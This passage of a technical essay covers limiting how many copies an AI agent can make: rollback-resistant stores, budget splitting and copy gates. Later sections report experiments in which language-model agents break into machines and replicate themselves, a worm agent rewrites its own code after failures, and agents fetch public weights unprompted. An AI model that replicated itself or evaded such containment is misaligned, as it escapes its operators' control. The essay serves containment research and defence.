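| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 or more | 4 |
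| 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 or more | 7 |

With *n* = 2*k* + *r* + 1 machines, a client can wait for only *n* − *k* answers, because *k* machines may never reply. Any two sets of *n* − *k* machines share at least *n* − 2*k* = *r* + 1 members. At most *r* of these can have rolled back, so at least one machine that answers the next read confirmed the latest write and still has it.

When harmless restarts are rarer than rollbacks, a smaller group is enough. A machine that has restarted still accepts writes but no longer answers reads, so it cannot return an old value. If a group has fewer machines than the formula requires, the algorithm may stop answering but still does not return outdated values. A copy limit should fail this way, because a gate that receives no answer blocks the copy.

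In a store that runs for years, it is hard to guarantee that at most *r* machines will ever roll back. Keshavarzi and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm, TEE-Rex, that allows any number of machines to roll back. Let *d* be the largest number of machines that crash permanently or never stop crashing and restarting, and let *c*, which is at least *d*, be the largest number that crash at least once. TEE-Rex needs *d* + *c* + 1 machines, the minimum for any register, so it needs four when *d* = 1 and *c* = 2. It never returns an outdated value. Clients are guaranteed to get answers if at least *n* − *d* machines eventually stop crashing and either the machines do not crash too often or at least *n* − *c* of them never crash.

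A machine under TEE-Rex rebuilds its state from the others after a restart, without a monotonic counter or durable storage. This is harder than it sounds. It would seem natural for the machine to ask a majority of the group and adopt the newest value, but Keshavarzi and colleagues point out that this is unsafe. Suppose machines A, B and C hold "1 left", and a write of "0 left" counts as complete once two of them have confirmed it:

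1. A receives "0 left", confirms it, crashes and loses it.
2. A restarts and asks B and C. The write has not reached either of them, so A adopts "1 left".
3. B receives "0 left" and confirms it. With confirmations from A and B, the write counts as complete.
4. A gate asks A and C for the balance, and both answer "1 left".

Nobody attacked the system in this example. Keshavarzi and colleagues also report serious safety bugs in some earlier published designs for registers that recover from crashes, so a designer should be wary of inventing a recovery procedure.

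Their bounds do not settle how many machines a copy budget needs, because a register cannot read the budget and deduct from it in one indivisible step. Two gates could both read "1 left" and both write "0 left", the same race that occurs between clones. The machines must also agree on the order of the deductions, so the bounds are at best a minimum for a store that holds a budget.

#### Protecting an ordinary database

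*ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) protects the whole disk instead of a single value. Its software sits between the file system and the disk and also sends every write to another machine. If an attacker crashes the computer and puts back an old disk, the software restores the missing data from the other machine. The database needs no changes.

Chu and colleagues distinguish between detecting a rollback and resisting it. A system that only detects the rollback refuses to continue, so the attacker can still shut it down, whereas one that resists recovers to a state it could have reached after an ordinary crash. Detection is enough to enforce a copy budget, but honest agents will prefer a store that also keeps working.

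*Rollbaccine* reduced speed by at most 19% in most tests, including those of the PostgreSQL database. The exception was a simulated mail server that constantly forces its writes to disk, which lost 71% of its throughput. A store for copy budgets also has to force its writes to disk, but far less often.

Programs need to force writes to disk because an attacker can exploit a crash without rolling anything back. Chu and colleagues describe a program that allows ten password guesses and keeps the count in a file. If the program does not force the new count to disk, an attacker can crash the machine before the count is saved, and the guess is not counted. *Rollbaccine* cannot prevent this, because an ordinary crash could have left the disk in the same state. For the same reason, the store in step 3 has to wait for the disk before it signs anything. *Rollbaccine* also would not stop an administrator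 from loading last week's backup into the running database, because it would treat the old balances as new writes and replicate them.

#### How much time does this cost?

*CVM-STORE* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing freshness services take 1 to 76 ms per update. Its overview of these services includes *ROTE* and Memoir. Even at 76 ms, a store that processes deductions one at a time could approve about 13 copies a second, or more than a million a day.

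Their own system stores data for whole virtual machines that run inside a TEE. These machines lack a trusted counter, so the system relies on a counter service elsewhere. Like the database of Bailleu and colleagues, it can combine many writes into one counter update, with updates 1 to 281 ms apart. A store for copy budgets would again have to wait for the update that covers a deduction before signing the approval.

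The counter service must also verify which program it is serving. Sommer and colleagues warn that an attacker could otherwise load old data into a modified program or attach a valid counter to the wrong program. Their service therefore checks an attestation before it releases any keys. The complete exchange takes about 188 ms.

### When a gate loses contact with the store

A gate that cannot reach the store can refuse every copy until the connection returns. This keeps the budget intact, but it lets anyone who can cut the connection block copying. It also prevents an agent from starting a replacement during the outage, which may be when its operator wants one.

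The alternative is to allot the budget in advance. A budget of 12 copies can be split into 3 at each of 4 sites, where each site has its own gate and store. The total cannot exceed 4 × 3 = 12, even if the sites never communicate. But a site can run out while others have copies to spare, as in this example of an outage:

| Site | Share | Copies requested | Approved | Refused | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
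| A | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Site A refuses two copies although the lineage still has six. If site C can reach site A, it can transfer two of its copies. C must lower its own share before A raises its share, and A must store the transfer's identifier so that a repeated message does not add the copies twice. If the message is lost, neither site can use the two copies until C resends it.

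Suppose site D then stops responding permanently. The other sites cannot determine whether it used its last copy before it failed, so they must count its whole share as used. An expiry date on the share would stop D from approving copies later but would not show what D had already approved.

Splitting the budget removes the need for constant contact but leaves four places to protect against rollback instead of one. If an operator restores site A's store to an earlier state after A has used its share, A can approve three more copies, and the lineage reaches 15. One such restore at every site brings the total to 24.

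A group of five machines can keep the balance together and require a majority for each deduction. If a network fault splits them into three and two, gates that can reach the three can still draw on the full balance, so none of it is wasted. Gates that can reach only the two must refuse every request, whereas a site with its own share could still approve some.

### Copies that no gate controls

All of these arrangements constrain an agent only if its copies need something that a gate can withhold, such as computing power or the key to the model's weights. A copy running on a stolen machine with freely available weights may not need either from the gate.

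Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, faced this problem in their own experiment. A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Theirs used a language model to work out how to enter each machine, and it ran in an isolated test network. The agent changed its own code several times after failing to break in or replicate. Guan and colleagues therefore treated nothing inside the agent's virtual machines as a security boundary. They held that containment must operate at a level of privilege the agent cannot reach, so they enforced it in the software beneath the virtual machines, which blocked outgoing network traffic by default.

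The same principle applies to a copy limit, because a replica that can rewrite its own code can remove any check that runs only in that code.

A gate also should not rely on agents to report their copies. The worm could change its code, so Guan and colleagues did not accept its logs as proof of how far it had spread. They probed each machine from outside and inside to confirm that a copy was running.

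#### How far have agents spread without a gate?

Guan and colleagues released their worm 15 times, for seven days each, on a network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it copied itself to 20.4 of them, or about 62%, and one chain of copies reached seven generations. The worm used a publicly available model that fits on a single high-end GPU, so it didn't rely on a commercial AI provider that could have refused its requests.

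The conditions favoured the worm. Guan and colleagues planted at least one weakness on every machine and gave the agent special tools for installing itself. In the main experiments, the copies also shared a pool of processors instead of running the model on the machines they had taken over. When the researchers tested running the model on those machines separately, it succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

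*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by the group Palisade Research, required the agent to break into a server and leave a working model there. The success rates below exclude runs in which the model refused the task:

| Model in control | Weights it copied | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
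| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Refusals made a large difference for some models. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 runs, and GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82.

In another test, a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B led to a chain of three copies across machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. None of the machines needed a gate's approval. If each had, a budget of two copies would have stopped the chain before its last step.

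The targets were easy because each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences. They also had to have suitable GPUs, which few servers on the internet have. The prompt named the server and told the agent to replicate. The experiments therefore measured whether models can copy themselves under these conditions, not whether they would try without instructions.

Claude and GPT could not copy themselves in these tests because their developers do not release the weights. An agent that runs on such a model needs the developer's service for every step, so the developer could act as a gate. With a public model, a gate that only controls the keys to one encrypted set of weights achieves little. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent found, without anyone suggesting it, that it could download the weights from a public website instead of copying them from its own machine.

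#### Anthropic's warning about small devices

On 12 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic warned that small models may be months away from copying themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. The company said such a program would be hard to shut down because "there's no centralized point to shut off" (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026). A gate would also lack a central point of control, since no provider approves what runs on a poorly secured television box.

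The tests behind the warning covered parts of this scenario separately. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes three of them:

- A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, managed to set up a model server on eight of nine types of hardware.
- Fifteen television boxes, at about $55 each, jointly ran a larger model at 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a word or part of a word. At that speed, a plan of 400 tokens takes about 17 minutes.
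- GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, spread through eight simulated Android devices that had deliberately been left open. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

In the last of these tests, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device rather than copying itself. No other public model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help, so the experiments did not show a small model spreading by itself. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* adds that the tests left out some security steps, and that Anthropic expects small models to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The devices' slow speed suggests that early replicators would spread slowly, as Anthropic also expects.

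#### Registration as a gate

Agents that want to do business are easier to reach than agents on stolen devices. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register AI systems as legal objects and tie each one to an identified person or company. Its definition of an AI agent expressly includes copies an agent makes of itself. Registration could also make it harder for an agent to get a new budget by posing as the founder of a new lineage, because an identifiable person or company would have to answer for each lineage.

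The threat of being refused business constrains an agent that has to pay for its servers, but not one that runs on other people's machines and buys nothing. The proposal is also untested, and its open questions include the governance of the registry, a formal threat model and empirical validation.
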